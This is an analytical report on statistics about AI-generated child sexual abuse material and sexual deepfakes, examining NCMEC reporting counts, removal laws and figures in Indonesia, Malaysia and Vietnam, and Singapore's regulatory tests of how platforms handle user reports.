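Only about 7,000 reports clearly involve a finished AI-made image, and some of those concern people who possessed one that somebody else had made. NCMEC's yearly report uses a much larger figure, 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM, which is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. The 145,000, about four fifths of the total, are the reports in which it is hardest to tell what happened. For example, if a user uploaded a known abuse image to a chatbot and the service blocked it at once, the company might send a report with a file and no prompt, even though nobody had made or altered anything. NCMEC doesn't state how many of the 145,000 were of this kind.

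The categories add up to about 330,000. Subtracting Amazon's reports from 1.5 million leaves about 400,000, and rounding explains only part of the gap.

Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is still about five times that of 2024, and OpenAI alone sent 75,000 reports in six months. These figures do not support the view that the problem is negligible, although McNulty told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes", which Pfefferkorn took as good news. The growth excluding Amazon may be steeper still, because Amazon's AI unit also sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If NCMEC counted those reports as AI-related, they made up nearly half of that year's 67,000, and Amazon's retraction covers only 2025. Some of the growth must come from companies that have started to offer AI tools or to scan what users upload to them.

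### AI-made images that companies did not label

Companies also leave the box unticked for many AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had marked just over 11,000, about 7% of that number. Amazon's million reports did not affect this comparison, because they included no files. The period starts nine months before companies could tick the box, but few AI-generated files would have arrived that early.

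The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* summarises the interview study for which Pfefferkorn had spoken to NCMEC. The researchers interviewed 52 people and found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically trying to tell whether it is AI-made, which leaves NCMEC and the police to work that out. The platforms were generally confident that they could detect AI-made CSAM, according to Pfefferkorn in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025), so a lack of ability does not seem to be the reason.

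Investigators urgently need to know whether an image is a photograph or AI-made, because a photograph may show a child who is being abused now. The staff's count of 158,000 files is a better guide to the amount of AI-made imagery than any count of ticked boxes, but NCMEC gives no error rate for the staff's judgements, and a realistic fake could pass as a photograph. The count also doesn't show how many people made the files, since one person with an image generator could have produced thousands. NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM, many of whom knew the offender. That is a minimum, since most children in reported images are never identified.

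### Asking the child instead of the company

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, a service for under-18s in the UK who want a nude or sexual image of themselves taken down or blocked. Since 2025, children have been able to indicate that they think the image is fake, so the label comes from the person in the picture.

According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports in 2025 included at least one image that the child believed to be fake. The first half of 2026 brought 420 such reports, more than double the 2025 monthly rate. IWF analysts judged the imagery illegal in 221 of the 2025 reports (56%) and 268 of the 2026 reports (64%).

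A girl who never took a nude picture of herself knows that the one in circulation is fake, but a platform can't tell that from the file. She also has little to gain from a false answer, because the service tries to remove real pictures too. Unlike NCMEC's box, the question has a single meaning, whether someone faked the image. But the answers can't separate AI from older methods, because the question also covers computer graphics and ordinary photo editing. The IWF announced that its analysts "confirmed" more AI or otherwise manipulated imagery than in 2025, but they confirmed only that the images were illegal, while the claim that they were fake came from the children's reports.

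The numbers are small, and they measure how many children asked for help, so they may have grown partly because more children heard of the service or noticed the new question. The announcement doesn't give the total number of Report Remove reports, so the share that involve fakes is unknown. The IWF's analysts also found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before (IWF, 2026).

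NCMEC has a comparable service, which shares the name Take It Down with a later federal law and creates hashes of images that people fear will spread. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions, covering over 273,000 images and videos. It accepts both real and AI-made ones, but NCMEC's yearly report does not separate the two. Adding the British question to this service would probably be easier than persuading hundreds of companies to complete a form correctly.

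### What has changed since

Amazon has changed its reporting more than NCMEC has changed its statistics. By August 2026 the company was having people review matches from the public web before reporting them, and it was including the file and its web address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The committee credits Grassley's inquiry into eight companies for these changes. Press coverage and NCMEC's complaints probably also contributed, since NCMEC had noticed improvements at Amazon early in the year, before the inquiry opened in April.

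xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has changed its reports too. It sent over 135,000 in 2025, and NCMEC at first found more than 90% of them unusable because they said too little about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. The company later resubmitted them with more detail, and it now includes the user's prompt when a report concerns image generation. That is welcome, but it will affect the breakdown. Some reports that would have counted as "no prompt" in 2025 may count as attempts to generate CSAM in 2026, even if users behave exactly as before.

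The form does not appear to have changed by early December 2026. In June, Ossoff (2026), a senator from Georgia, was still asking NCMEC to define when a report has a "generative AI nexus" and to provide yearly counts that separate chatbot conversations from AI-made images. He asked for a reply by 22 July, but no answer appears to be public.

NCMEC had not corrected its totals by June, two months after Amazon's retraction. In its yearly report, it still counted 1.5 million AI-related reports and described Amazon's share as "potential CSAM", without mentioning that Amazon had withdrawn nearly all of it. Removing the retracted reports would cut the AI total by more than 70% and lower the CyberTipline's overall total from 21.3 million to about 20.3 million. If NCMEC leaves the 2025 figure unchanged, the 2026 total will probably be much lower because Amazon no longer reports unreviewed matches,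 and some readers will mistake this for a fall in AI-made abuse.

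## Removal deadlines in Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam

In much of Southeast Asia, government officials order platforms to remove content and then publish figures on how often the platforms complied. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission flagged 697,061 posts between January 2024 and November 2025, and platforms removed 92% of them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Online Safety Act needed to make platforms accountable for local laws* (2025). Gambling and fraud made up 85% of those posts. Officials in Indonesia and Vietnam have similar powers, and each of the three countries uses the same system for sexual deepfakes as for betting advertisements and political posts.

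### Indonesia's 24 hours and four hours

Indonesia's basic rules are in *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020*. Any private website or app that serves Indonesians, including a foreign one, must register, and the Ministry of Communication and Informatics can block it if it does not.

In Indonesia, members of the public, government bodies, the police and courts can all request a removal, but the minister issues the order to the platform. If the colleague in the hypothetical case lived there, she would identify herself to the ministry and send a screenshot, the web address and her reasons. The network would have 24 hours from receiving the minister's order to take the picture down, but the regulation sets no limit on how long the ministry may take to issue that order.

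Platforms have four hours to remove urgent content, which includes terrorist content, child pornography, and content that unsettles the public and disturbs public order. The urgent category does not include adult pornography, and the regulation does not mention deepfakes. Platforms may therefore have to remove a political post that officials consider unsettling within four hours, but may have 24 hours to remove a faked nude picture of an adult.

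In Indonesia, a platform that misses the removal deadline receives up to three warning letters and a fine. The minister can then have internet providers block the whole service. If the removal request came from a member of the public, the minister must first consider the platform's reasons, but if it came from officials or a court, the regulation requires the block and mentions no such step. To request that access be restored, a blocked service must prove that the content is gone and attach a court order or a recommendation from the authorities. *Content moderation rule threatens freedom of speech* (The Jakarta Post, 2021) objects that nobody can appeal against the removal order itself.

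Since October 2024 the ministry, now called Komdigi, has enforced these limits through the SAMAN compliance system. According to Makarim & Taira S.'s *Update on Fines and Content Takedowns for Online Platforms in Indonesia*, a year-long pilot covered pornography, gambling, terrorism and a few other subjects, and the system has applied to all prohibited content since 28 October 2025. Makarim & Taira S. writes that the size of a fine depends on the type of content, earlier warnings, the company's annual sales and the number of views.

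Indonesia fined X over pornographic content during the pilot. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued ruling against X Corp* reports that X complied two days after a letter of 20 September 2025 but did not pay, and the ministry raised the fine to 78.125 million rupiah (less than $5,000). Digital Watch's *Indonesia fines Platform X for pornographic content violations* reports that X paid in December, after a third warning. The fine is under a tenth of the maximum US penalty for a single violation of the Take It Down Act. Large companies have far more reason to fear a block, which Indonesia and Malaysia imposed on xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026.

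### Malaysia's licences and its Online Safety Act

Platforms with at least eight million users in Malaysia have needed a licence since January 2025. Since January 2026 the law has treated them as licensed whether or not they applied, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Online safety in Malaysia* (2026). The law firm thought X fell below the threshold. But in March the deputy communications minister named X among five licence holders with a local representative, on whom the government can serve legal documents, according to Bernama's *90 Per Cent Of Online Takedown Requests Complied With* (2026).

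The Government of Malaysia's *Online Safety Act 2025* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, lets a victim report an image to the platform, to the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) or to both. The platform has one hour to acknowledge the report and another 12 hours to assess it. If it thinks the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or financial fraud, which the Act calls "priority harmful content", it must hide the image at once for 24 hours while it decides. It has four hours to hide other harmful content.

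The Act does not treat non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults as a priority. None of its nine categories of harmful content mentions AI, so a sexual deepfake would have to count as obscene, indecent or harassing. Even so, if the platform used all the time it had, the colleague's picture would disappear 17 hours after her report, well within the 48 hours that US law allows, and it would stay hidden during the review.

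The Act's wording is weaker than this timetable implies. A platform "shall" hide priority content but "may" hide other harmful content. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe both as duties, but a platform that read "may" literally could leave the deepfake up while reviewing the report. If it then judged the picture harmful but kept it online, MCMC could order its removal.

The Act also requires platforms to dismiss a report if another report already covers the same thing. If the colleague and forty friends reported the same picture, the platform would have to dismiss 40 of the 41 reports. Its statistics could then show a 98% dismissal rate even though it had handled the case correctly.

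If MCMC agrees with a victim's complaint that content is harmful, it must order the platform to remove the content permanently. If the image is on an unlicensed site, MCMC orders network providers in Malaysia to block access. Blocking could help with the unresponsive foreign hosts in Point de Contact's French data, although people in other countries would still be able to see the image. Ignoring an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to 1 million ringgit (about $250,000), plus up to 100,000 ringgit for each day the offence continues after conviction. Platforms that neglect their general safety duties risk a penalty of up to 10 million ringgit. Mayer Brown's *Short Deadlines, Significant Penalties* (2026) notes that directors and compliance officers can also face charges personally.

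Malaysia's law protects uploaders more than the Take It Down Act does. The platform must tell them that it has acted, and they have 15 days to object, though the law says only that the platform "may" reconsider. Anyone aggrieved by an MCMC order can appeal to a tribunal chaired by a High Court judge. The minister appoints the tribunal's members and can remove them for reasons that include unsatisfactory performance. The tribunal's decisions are final, and a court can review MCMC's actions only after the person has used the other remedies in the Malaysian law. The tribunal does not hear complaints about a platform's own decisions, so an uploader whose lawful picture was removed after a false report to the platform could not appeal to it.

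The new rules come closest to addressing deepfakes in a code that took effect on 1 June 2026. The code requires platforms to label generated or manipulated media prominently, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (2026).

The Act also excludes private messaging, which it defines as sending content to a specific and limited number of people. Over the summer MCMC consulted on a more detailed definition, which could determine whether the Act covers large chat groups that share such pictures.

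MCMC took its first formal enforcement action in May, when it issued a demand to TikTok over what it called a persistent failure to moderate offensive content, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia issues a statutory demand to TikTok over content moderation failures*.

### Vietnam's Decree 147

Of the three countries, Vietnam gives officials the most power. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 147/2024/ND-CP* (2024) took effect on 25 December 2024. Foreign services must remove unlawful content within 24 hours of a request from the information ministry, the Ministry of Public Security or another authorised body, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam requires Facebook, Google to remove illegal content in 24 hours* (2024). No court has to approve the request. Vietnamese law generally allows complaints against officials' decisions, but a complaint would seldom succeed before the deadline.

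Users in Vietnam can also complain, and platforms then have 48 hours to remove content that violates Article 8 of the 2018 cybersecurity law, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam introduces additional requirements relating to provision of information and internet services*. Article 8 prohibits spreading false information, among other acts. It does not name deepfakes, but a fake nude is false information about the person shown, so a complaint could reasonably rely on it. A new cybersecurity law, passed in December 2025, replaced the 2018 law in July 2026.

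The decree also requires platforms to act against accounts, pages and groups with five violations in 30 days or ten in 90. According to the Vietnamese firm ASL Law, the authorities' requests determine what counts as a violation. An uploader can therefore lose an account because of orders that no independent body has checked.

ITIF's *Vietnam’s Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), a critique by a US think tank, states that platforms must remove over 90% of the content the authorities flag or face substantial penalties. A removal rate of 91% in Vietnam would therefore show mainly that companies had met a quota.

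### What Malaysia's 92% is made of

Malaysia publishes the most detailed figures of the three countries. Free Malaysia Today's report gives the number of requests and removals for three subjects. The second-to-last row was calculated by subtraction.

| Subject, January 2024 to November 2025 | Posts flagged | Posts removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 438,520 | 421,245 | 96% |
| Fraud and scams | 154,253 | 147,100 | 95% |
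| Bullying and harassment | 49,321 | 37,508 | 76% |
| Everything else | 54,967 | 33,104 | 60% |
| Total | 697,061 | 638,957 | 92% |

Platforms removed nearly everything in the two subjects where they and the regulator rarely disagree. Moderators and Malaysian officials, for example, see betting advertisements in much the same way. In the other two subjects, where context matters more, platforms refused between a quarter and two fifths of the requests. Sexual deepfakes fall somewhere within these two subjects. If platforms had refused 5,000 more requests, all about deepfakes, the overall removal rate would have fallen by only 0.7 percentage points.

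Between January 2022 and the start of March 2026, the regulator asked platforms to remove 6,481 pornographic items, and they took down 80%, according to Bernama's *80 Pct of 6,481 Pornographic Content Removed Following MCMC Requests* (2026). The communications ministry also counted 82,076 "immoral" items removed by July 2025, as The Sun's *Over 82,000 immoral social media posts removed by MCMC since 2022* reports. That is about 16 times the number of pornographic items removed, so most of the immoral items must have fallen outside what MCMC calls pornography. Neither count separates consensual pictures from NCII.

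#### Several counts of deepfakes

Malaysian ministers have also given parliament totals for deepfakes, which no other government discussed so far has done.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Requests or complaints | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Malaysia Today's *2,354 deepfake, 46,966 fake posts taken down since 2022, says govt* (2025) | January 2022 to 15 October 2025 | Deepfake content | 3,074 requests | 77% |
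| The Star's *MCMC sought removal of 240,000 harmful online contents since 2022* (2026) | 2022 to 2025 | Deepfake content | 4,259 requests | 93% |
| Free Malaysia Today's *Over 5,400 fake image takedown requests from MCMC since 2022* (2026) | January 2022 to 15 January 2026 | Deepfaked or otherwise manipulated images | 5,409 requests | 92% |
| Bernama's *Over 11,600 Deepfake Content Taken Down Since 2024* (2026) | January 2024 to 15 June 2026 | Complaints about AI misuse | 12,496 complaints | More than 11,600 items |

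The removal rate rose from 77% to 93% when the ministry added the last eleven weeks of 2025. That would mean platforms removed about 1,600 items in a period when MCMC requested only 1,185. They may have cleared a backlog, or the ministry may have changed its definition or recounted. The next fifteen days added 1,150 requests, more than a quarter of the number for the previous four years. Grok's sexualised images may explain part of that jump, but the total that includes those fifteen days also covers "otherwise manipulated" images, which the earlier totals may not.

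These totals may include deepfakes that aren't sexual. Only the communications minister's figures for January to mid-August 2025 appear to separate deepfakes by subject. The Sun reports 439 requests about deepfake scams, with 417 items removed, and 203 requests about bullying or harassment that used deepfakes. Facebook accounted for 104 of the 203, TikTok for 98 and X for one. Fake nudes of private people would probably be among the 203, along with fakes that embarrass someone in other ways.

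#### A new law that officials rarely used

In the first two months of 2026, MCMC made 115,161 removal requests. Only 32 cases fell under the Online Safety Act, and platforms removed the content in 31 of them, according to Bernama. Six cases concerned obscene harassment. MCMC made the other requests under the older communications law, where the outcome largely depends on the platforms' own rules. As late as August 2026, the deputy minister said that platforms had "the final say" (Bernama, 2026). So the Malaysian totals for 2026 still mostly measure how often companies agree with the regulator, and the 97% removal rate under the Act is based on too few cases to compare with them.

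None of these totals includes a time to action, even though the new rules consist largely of deadlines.

The volume also raises doubts about how carefully officials check each item. The Star's *Years of effort to take down posts* (2026) reports that MCMC identified 345,712 harmful items in the first half of 2026, about 91% of them gambling and scams, and that each request takes 30 to 45 minutes to prepare. The minister put the total at 19.7 years of work, which assumes someone working around the clock. At 40 hours a week it is more than 80 years, or about 170 people working full time for those six months. The minister wants software agents to take over some of the work, which would speed up requests but further reduce the human judgement applied to each one.

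#### Indonesia's blocked items

Indonesia's ministry Komdigi blocked 2.8 million items between October 2024 and September 2025, of which 2.1 million concerned gambling, according to Databoks' *Kominfo blocks 2.1 million pieces of content until September 2025* (2025). The article describes these as content on social media, but 1.93 million of the gambling items were websites and IP addresses, so about 69% of the total was blocked sites rather than posts that platforms removed. The total doesn't show how many removals the ministry requested, so it gives no removal rate.

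### What the companies publish about the same requests

Company reports on government requests are hard to use as a check on the officials' totals because they use different units. Tech Economy reports that TikTok received 5,141 government removal requests from Malaysia in the first half of 2025, the most from any of 89 countries. MCMC flagged an average of about 180,000 posts every six months across all platforms, and TikTok's share was probably much larger than 5,141 posts. One request can list many posts, and MCMC may also send some reports through channels that TikTok does not count as government requests.

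A count of takedown demands can mislead because one demand can name many sites. Automattic's *Government takedown demands* reports that Tumblr received 97 demands from Malaysian agencies and courts in the second half of 2024, naming 368 sites. In the first half of 2025 it received only 15, a fall of 85%, but these named 383 sites, slightly more than before.

Google publishes the number of both requests and items. In the first half of 2021, Indonesia ranked tenth globally by requests but first by items, according to Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021*. Vietnam ranked ninth by requests and seventh by items, and Malaysia was not in the top ten on either list. Google also counts requests that only ask it to check content against its own rules. Maynard, who republishes the data, counts content that was already gone as removed, so a request listing only dead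 links would have a removal rate of 100%.

Meta reports twice a year on content it restricts because of local law. These reports should not include a deepfake that MCMC reported and Meta deleted under its own nudity policy. Meta is more likely to delete a victim's image under that policy than to restrict it under local law, so its figures for Malaysia may reflect religious insults or political posts more than NCII.

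Tumblr also publishes the reason for each removal. In both half-years, every Malaysian and Indonesian demand led to a removal because the content broke Tumblr's own rules, never because of the demand alone. Neither government wrote those rules, so this is modest evidence that the demands were reasonable, although Indonesia made very few and a company's rules may prohibit lawful pictures.

### The dispute over deadlines

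MCMC's deputy managing director, Zurkarnain Yasin, told Free Malaysia Today that the 92% figure "can be misleading" because 58,104 harmful posts remained online. He thinks global moderation rules ignore Malaysian law and context. MCMC expects 100% compliance under the new Act. Free Malaysia Today's *What the Online Safety Act changes and how it works* (2026) adds that even a few unresolved cases can expose many users to harm.

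The argument is strong for sexual deepfakes. An official who speaks the victim's language can explain a caption that a foreign moderator would misunderstand. A platform is also less likely to ignore a regulator than a new account, such as those the Michigan researchers used to test X.

But Zurkarnain treats every refusal as a failure by the platform. Some of the 58,104 posts may have been lawful criticism, satire or news that MCMC had misjudged, and the total doesn't separate these from the posts it judged correctly. Until 2026, a Malaysian removal rate gave some indication of whether platforms agreed with MCMC, because they could refuse without breaking the law. A rate close to 100% under threat of prosecution would no longer do so, since a company that disagreed would usually comply anyway.

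The legal categories make such disagreements likely. Malaysia's list of harmful content includes material that "may promote feelings of ill-will or hostility" or disturb public tranquillity. Eight of the 31 items that platforms removed under the Act in its first two months were hate speech that officials considered disruptive to public order. Some of those posts may have been vicious, but the published count does not describe their content.

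In Indonesia, the digital-rights group SAFEnet complains that the government has not defined the categories in SAMAN clearly or measurably, according to APSN (2025). Human Rights Watch (2021) called Regulation 5 "a tool for censorship". According to the article in The Jakarta Post, a platform with four or 24 hours can hardly check a report thoroughly. The article also notes that the government shut down the internet in Papua in 2019 and that a court later ruled this unlawful. The shutdown was not a removal order, but it blocked lawful online speech across the region, and the ruling came too late to prevent that.

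In Vietnam, the dispute is about the law itself. *An analysis of Decree 147 on social media* (Altman-Lupu and Swanton, 2025), written for the rights group Project88, describes the decree's restrictions as extreme. Reuters reported in 2020 that state-owned telecoms companies had slowed Facebook's local servers for about seven weeks, until the company agreed to restrict more "anti-state" posts. Those posts may have been illegal under Vietnamese law, as officials would say. But international human-rights standards protect much peaceful criticism of a government, so a removal can be legal in Vietnam and still be censorship. Even an accurate removal rate doesn't show whether the removals were censorship.

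Separate deadlines would ease the conflict. Governments could set a limit of a few hours for requests from the person shown in an image, and require a court decision before political posts are removed. Indonesia's regulation does nearly the opposite, giving platforms four hours to remove posts that disturb public order and 24 hours to remove pornography.

Outsiders would also need to see a sample of the orders to judge whether they were justified. Malaysia's Act requires MCMC to keep a register of its directions to companies, but gives only licensed companies the right to inspect it, for a fee. The register covers directions about compliance with the Act and need not include MCMC's orders to remove individual posts.

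## Singapore's tests of platforms' reports

Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), tests how platforms handle reports instead of relying only on what they publish. It finds posts that break a platform's rules, reports them as an ordinary user would, and records what the platform does. In the two rounds of tests it has published, most platforms missed many valid reports and took days to act on the others.

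### The Code of Practice

IMDA's Code of Practice for Online Safety has applied since July 2023 to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and HardwareZone, a local discussion forum. These services must limit users' exposure to six kinds of harmful content, including sexual content and cyberbullying. They must look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) themselves and remove it swiftly, and act on users' reports "in a timely and diligent manner". Unlike the rules in neighbouring countries, the Code sets no deadline in hours. It also has no category for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or AI-made images, so the colleague's deepfake would count as sexual content.

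Each service files a yearly report, which IMDA publishes on its website. The Code suggests what to include, such as the number of reports from users in Singapore, the removals that followed and how long these took. But a service may use other figures if IMDA agrees. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have twice failed to provide figures for how long they take to act on reports. Meta explained that it had concentrated on measuring the content it finds before anyone reports it.

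IMDA can also ask platforms to explain their figures. Instagram's removals for "child endangerment" in Singapore rose from 4,712 in its first report to 14,700 in its second, and Instagram did not explain the increase at first. When IMDA asked, Instagram said that it now removed more types of sexual content and that a new measurement method counted more Singapore users. The two reporting periods also overlap by four months, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

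Under the Broadcasting Act, IMDA can order a social media service to block access to "egregious" content. It has not reported the number of such orders in its assessments. The maximum penalty under the Act is S$1 million (less than US$800,000), according to *X and TikTok face regulatory heat in Singapore*, an article on the marketing site ContentGrip.

### Reports that IMDA knew were valid

For its *Online Safety Assessment Report 2024* (2025), the regulator IMDA ran "mystery shopper" tests in which it reported more than 1,000 posts that broke the rules of the platform they were on. IMDA used posts that were already online, whereas the Michigan researchers uploaded their own pictures to X. When platforms did not act on reports, IMDA contacted the companies directly, and they then removed every remaining post on all six platforms. IMDA repeated the tests for its *Online Safety Assessment Report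 2025*, published at the end of March 2026.

| Platform | Valid reports acted on, 2024 → 2025 | Average time in IMDA's tests, 2024 → 2025 | Company's own figure for 2024 | Company's own figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 53% → 81% | 9 → 4 days | None | None |
| HardwareZone | 89% → 93% | 3 → 2 days | Average of 21 hours | 3 hours for sexual content |
| Instagram | 2% → 54% | 7 → 4 days | None | None |
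| TikTok | 39% → 25% | 5 → 4 days | 90.7% of removals within 24 hours | Median of 22.5 hours for removals |
| X | 54% → 74% | 10 → 5 days | Median of 15 hours | Median of 69 hours |
| YouTube | 46% → 68% | 5 → 4 days | None | None |

The percentages measure the share of valid reports that a platform recognises, which a company cannot work out from its own logs. TikTok evaluated 954,289 reports from Singapore users in the later period and found violations in 36,602 of them, or 3.8%. If it recognised a quarter of valid reports, as in IMDA's test, about 146,000 reports were valid and TikTok missed about 110,000 of them. This estimate is rough because the posts in IMDA's test may not resemble what users normally report.

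Meta wrote in its yearly reports that most user reports concern content that breaks no rule. IMDA replied that this was "not necessarily true", because Facebook had missed almost half of the valid reports in IMDA's test. Both statements can be correct, because the test included only valid reports and so didn't measure how many mistaken ones Meta receives.

For the same reason, the test does not measure over-removal. Instagram's rise from 2% to 54% is welcome, but nobody outside Meta knows whether Instagram also began removing more lawful pictures. IMDA could find out by including some harmless posts in its next test.

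### Why the companies' times are shorter

Companies reported much shorter times than IMDA found in its tests, partly because the companies and IMDA measured different things. X gave a median, whereas IMDA used an average, and TikTok counted only videos that it removed. HardwareZone's 21 hours and IMDA's three days were both averages, so the choice of statistic can't explain that gap. IMDA may have picked harder cases than the forum usually receives.

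The two measures can also move in opposite directions. X's own median rose from 15 to 69 hours between its two reports, while its average in IMDA's tests fell from ten days to five. In its published reply to IMDA, X mentioned the fall in its test average but not the rise in its own median.

A fast response can also be wrong. IMDA found 17 posts with terrorist content on TikTok in 2025. When it reported some of them through the app, TikTok replied within 30 minutes that they broke no rule, but removed them after IMDA contacted the company. If a platform measured the time to any decision, mistakes like these would make its responses look faster.

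IMDA's own averages have a weakness too, because they appear to cover only posts that a platform acted on. IMDA also does not state how long it waited before contacting the company. Instagram acted on 2% of at most 365 posts in the first round, so its seven-day average would be based on at most nine posts.

### Sexual content and CSAM

IMDA found that several platforms handled sexual content worse than other kinds of content. In the second round, Facebook acted on 60% of reported sexual content, compared with 81% overall. X took an average of nine days to remove sexual content, up from seven in the first round, although it had become much faster overall. Instagram took 5.7 days and YouTube 5.1, both longer than their overall averages.

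"Sexual content" includes ordinary pornography, and IMDA does not separate NCII or AI-made images from it. The category is narrower on X because X allows adults to post consensual nudity. The posts that broke X's rules may have included NCII or pornography without the required label, but IMDA does not describe them.

X's yearly report does have a line for NCII. In the year to March 2025, X received 133 reports of non-consensual nudity from Singapore users but removed 5,300 items after user reports, about 40 times as many. X explained that people had reported some of this content under other headings. A count of NCII reports can therefore greatly understate how often people complain about it.

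X reported no removals under its rule on "synthetic and manipulated media", and users cannot file reports under that rule. But in the EU database, it labelled almost everything as synthetic media. Neither source shows how many deepfakes X removed.

IMDA also searched for CSAM that platforms had failed to find. It found 33 cases on X involving users in Singapore in 2024 and 73 in 2025. X removed the 73 only after IMDA pointed them out, although most had been online for months, with averages ranging from 9 to 31 weeks. About two thirds of the cases involved accounts that shared CSAM or linked to it elsewhere. The rest involved users who appeared to be under 18 posting explicit pictures of themselves. IMDA does not say whether AI made any of the images.

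X reported taking a median of 4.7 hours to act on reports of child sexual exploitation. This is compatible with IMDA's finding because the median covers only posts that someone reported. X received 3.1 million such reports from Singapore users, and almost 96% came from accounts that it later suspended for spam and other violations. If the median includes those reports, it mostly measures how quickly X dealt with spam.

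In its reply, X called the 73 cases very few compared with the volume of posts and the 4.9 million accounts it had suspended worldwide over CSAM. But the 73 are only the cases IMDA found, and IMDA had told X about the same warning signs, such as coded words, a year earlier. The increase from 33 does not prove that CSAM on X doubled, because although IMDA used the same detection method both times, it doesn't report how many accounts or posts it searched.

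IMDA sent letters of caution to X over CSAM and to TikTok over terrorist content. It placed both under "enhanced supervision", which requires them to meet IMDA regularly and report on their progress. Their next yearly reports were due on 30 June 2026. IMDA does not appear to have published a third assessment by early December.

### What the small samples leave uncertain

In the first round, IMDA reported between 35 and 365 posts on each platform, depending on how easily it could find harmful posts connected with Singapore. It did not publish the number for each platform, and it published no sample sizes for the second round.

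A random sample of 35 posts has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way for a result near 50%, and a sample of 365 has a margin of about five. TikTok's drop from 39% to 25% could easily be chance if IMDA reported about 35 posts to it each time, but almost certainly is not if IMDA reported 365. Instagram's improvement is too large to be chance at either sample size. The results for single subjects are even less reliable. For example, Facebook's 60% for sexual content could be three posts out of five.

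IMDA's samples were not random either, so the margins of error are too narrow. The mix of subjects in a sample affects the overall rate because platforms handle some subjects much worse than others. TikTok acted on 4% of reported content that endangered public health, so a few more such posts in the sample could have lowered its overall rate.

It is also unclear whether all the posts broke the rules. IMDA's evidence that they did is that the companies removed every remaining post when it contacted them. The companies may have recognised their mistakes, or they may have preferred not to argue with their regulator about a few hundred posts. An independent reviewer could check a sample of the posts.

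Meta objected that its systems review the most harmful and fastest-spreading posts first, which the test might not have taken into account. This could explain why Facebook and Instagram were slow, and perhaps why they had not reached some reports before IMDA stepped in. It is less reassuring for victims, because a deepfake shared among twenty classmates may never spread fast enough to move up the queue.

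TikTok called the tests "a small snapshot" and argued that its nearly one million reports more fully reflected how its system works. But a few hundred posts with known answers can reveal errors that a million reports cannot if nobody outside the company has checked the decisions. In February 2025, after the first assessment, TikTok (2025) announced that it led IMDA's safety rating, although it had acted on only 39% of the test reports. The claim may have been accurate, because the rating also covers safety tools and the quality of yearly reports, but a victim could have learned little from it about how likely TikTok was to act on her report.

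### The Online Safety Commission

IMDA's Code covers how platforms work in general. To help individual victims, Singapore's parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act in November 2025. The Act covers 13 kinds of harm and created a Commissioner of Online Safety, supported by the Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026. The Commission is starting with five of the 13 harms: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them), online harassment and online stalking. According to the Chinese news site Newsgd, the definition of intimate image abuse explicitly includes AI-generated images. Other fabricated material about a person falls under a separate category that the Commission will take up later, so victims of non-sexual deepfakes may have to wait.

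Under the procedure described in the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026), if the colleague lived in Singapore, she could report the picture to the Commission without first complaining to the platform, whereas a victim of harassment must complain to the platform and wait 24 hours. Reporting is free, and a friend could file for the colleague with her written permission. If the Commissioner has "reason to suspect" online harm, he can order the uploader, a group's administrator or the platform to act, for example by disabling access to the picture.

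Ignoring an order is a crime. When the government introduced the bill, The Straits Times' *Online Safety Commission* (2025) reported maximum penalties of S$20,000 and 12 months in prison for individuals, and S$500,000 for organisations, plus up to S$50,000 a day while the offence continues. According to Xinhua's *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital abuse* (2026), the Commission can also have internet providers block a site or app stores withdraw an app. According to The Straits Times, the orders to platforms stop access in Singapore, so people abroad might still see the picture.

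Suspicion is a low standard, so some orders will probably cover lawful images. People eligible under the Act have 14 days to ask the Commissioner to reconsider, and can then pay S$200 to appeal to an independent panel, whose six members the minister appoints.

Victims can also sue a platform that fails to take reasonable steps within a reasonable time after they notify it, a right that US law largely denies them. Large platforms that the government names must act within fixed periods unless they can convince the court that meeting the deadline was not reasonable. A victim who wins a claim over intimate images receives at least S$5,000 (a little under US$4,000) for each image. Victims who don't know who posted an image can ask the Commission to help identify the person so that they can sue.

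*Young victims of doxing among 200 cases* (Koh, 2026) reports that the Commission received about 200 reports in its first month. In one case, a pornographic website obeyed an order to take down an intimate recording uploaded without consent. By the end of the second month, the Commission had received more than 500 reports, mostly about doxxing and harassment. The Commissioner, Francis Ng, has spoken about a sextortion case involving AI (Zachariah, 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months*), but no total for sexual deepfakes appears to be public.

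A survey that Koh describes suggests that some victims do not report. SG Her Empowerment, a non-profit that runs a support centre for victims, surveyed 1,048 people in April, and a quarter had experienced online harm in the past year. Among 15- to 34-year-olds, men were more likely than women to have faced fabricated intimate images such as sexual deepfakes. This surprising result may depend on a small number of answers.

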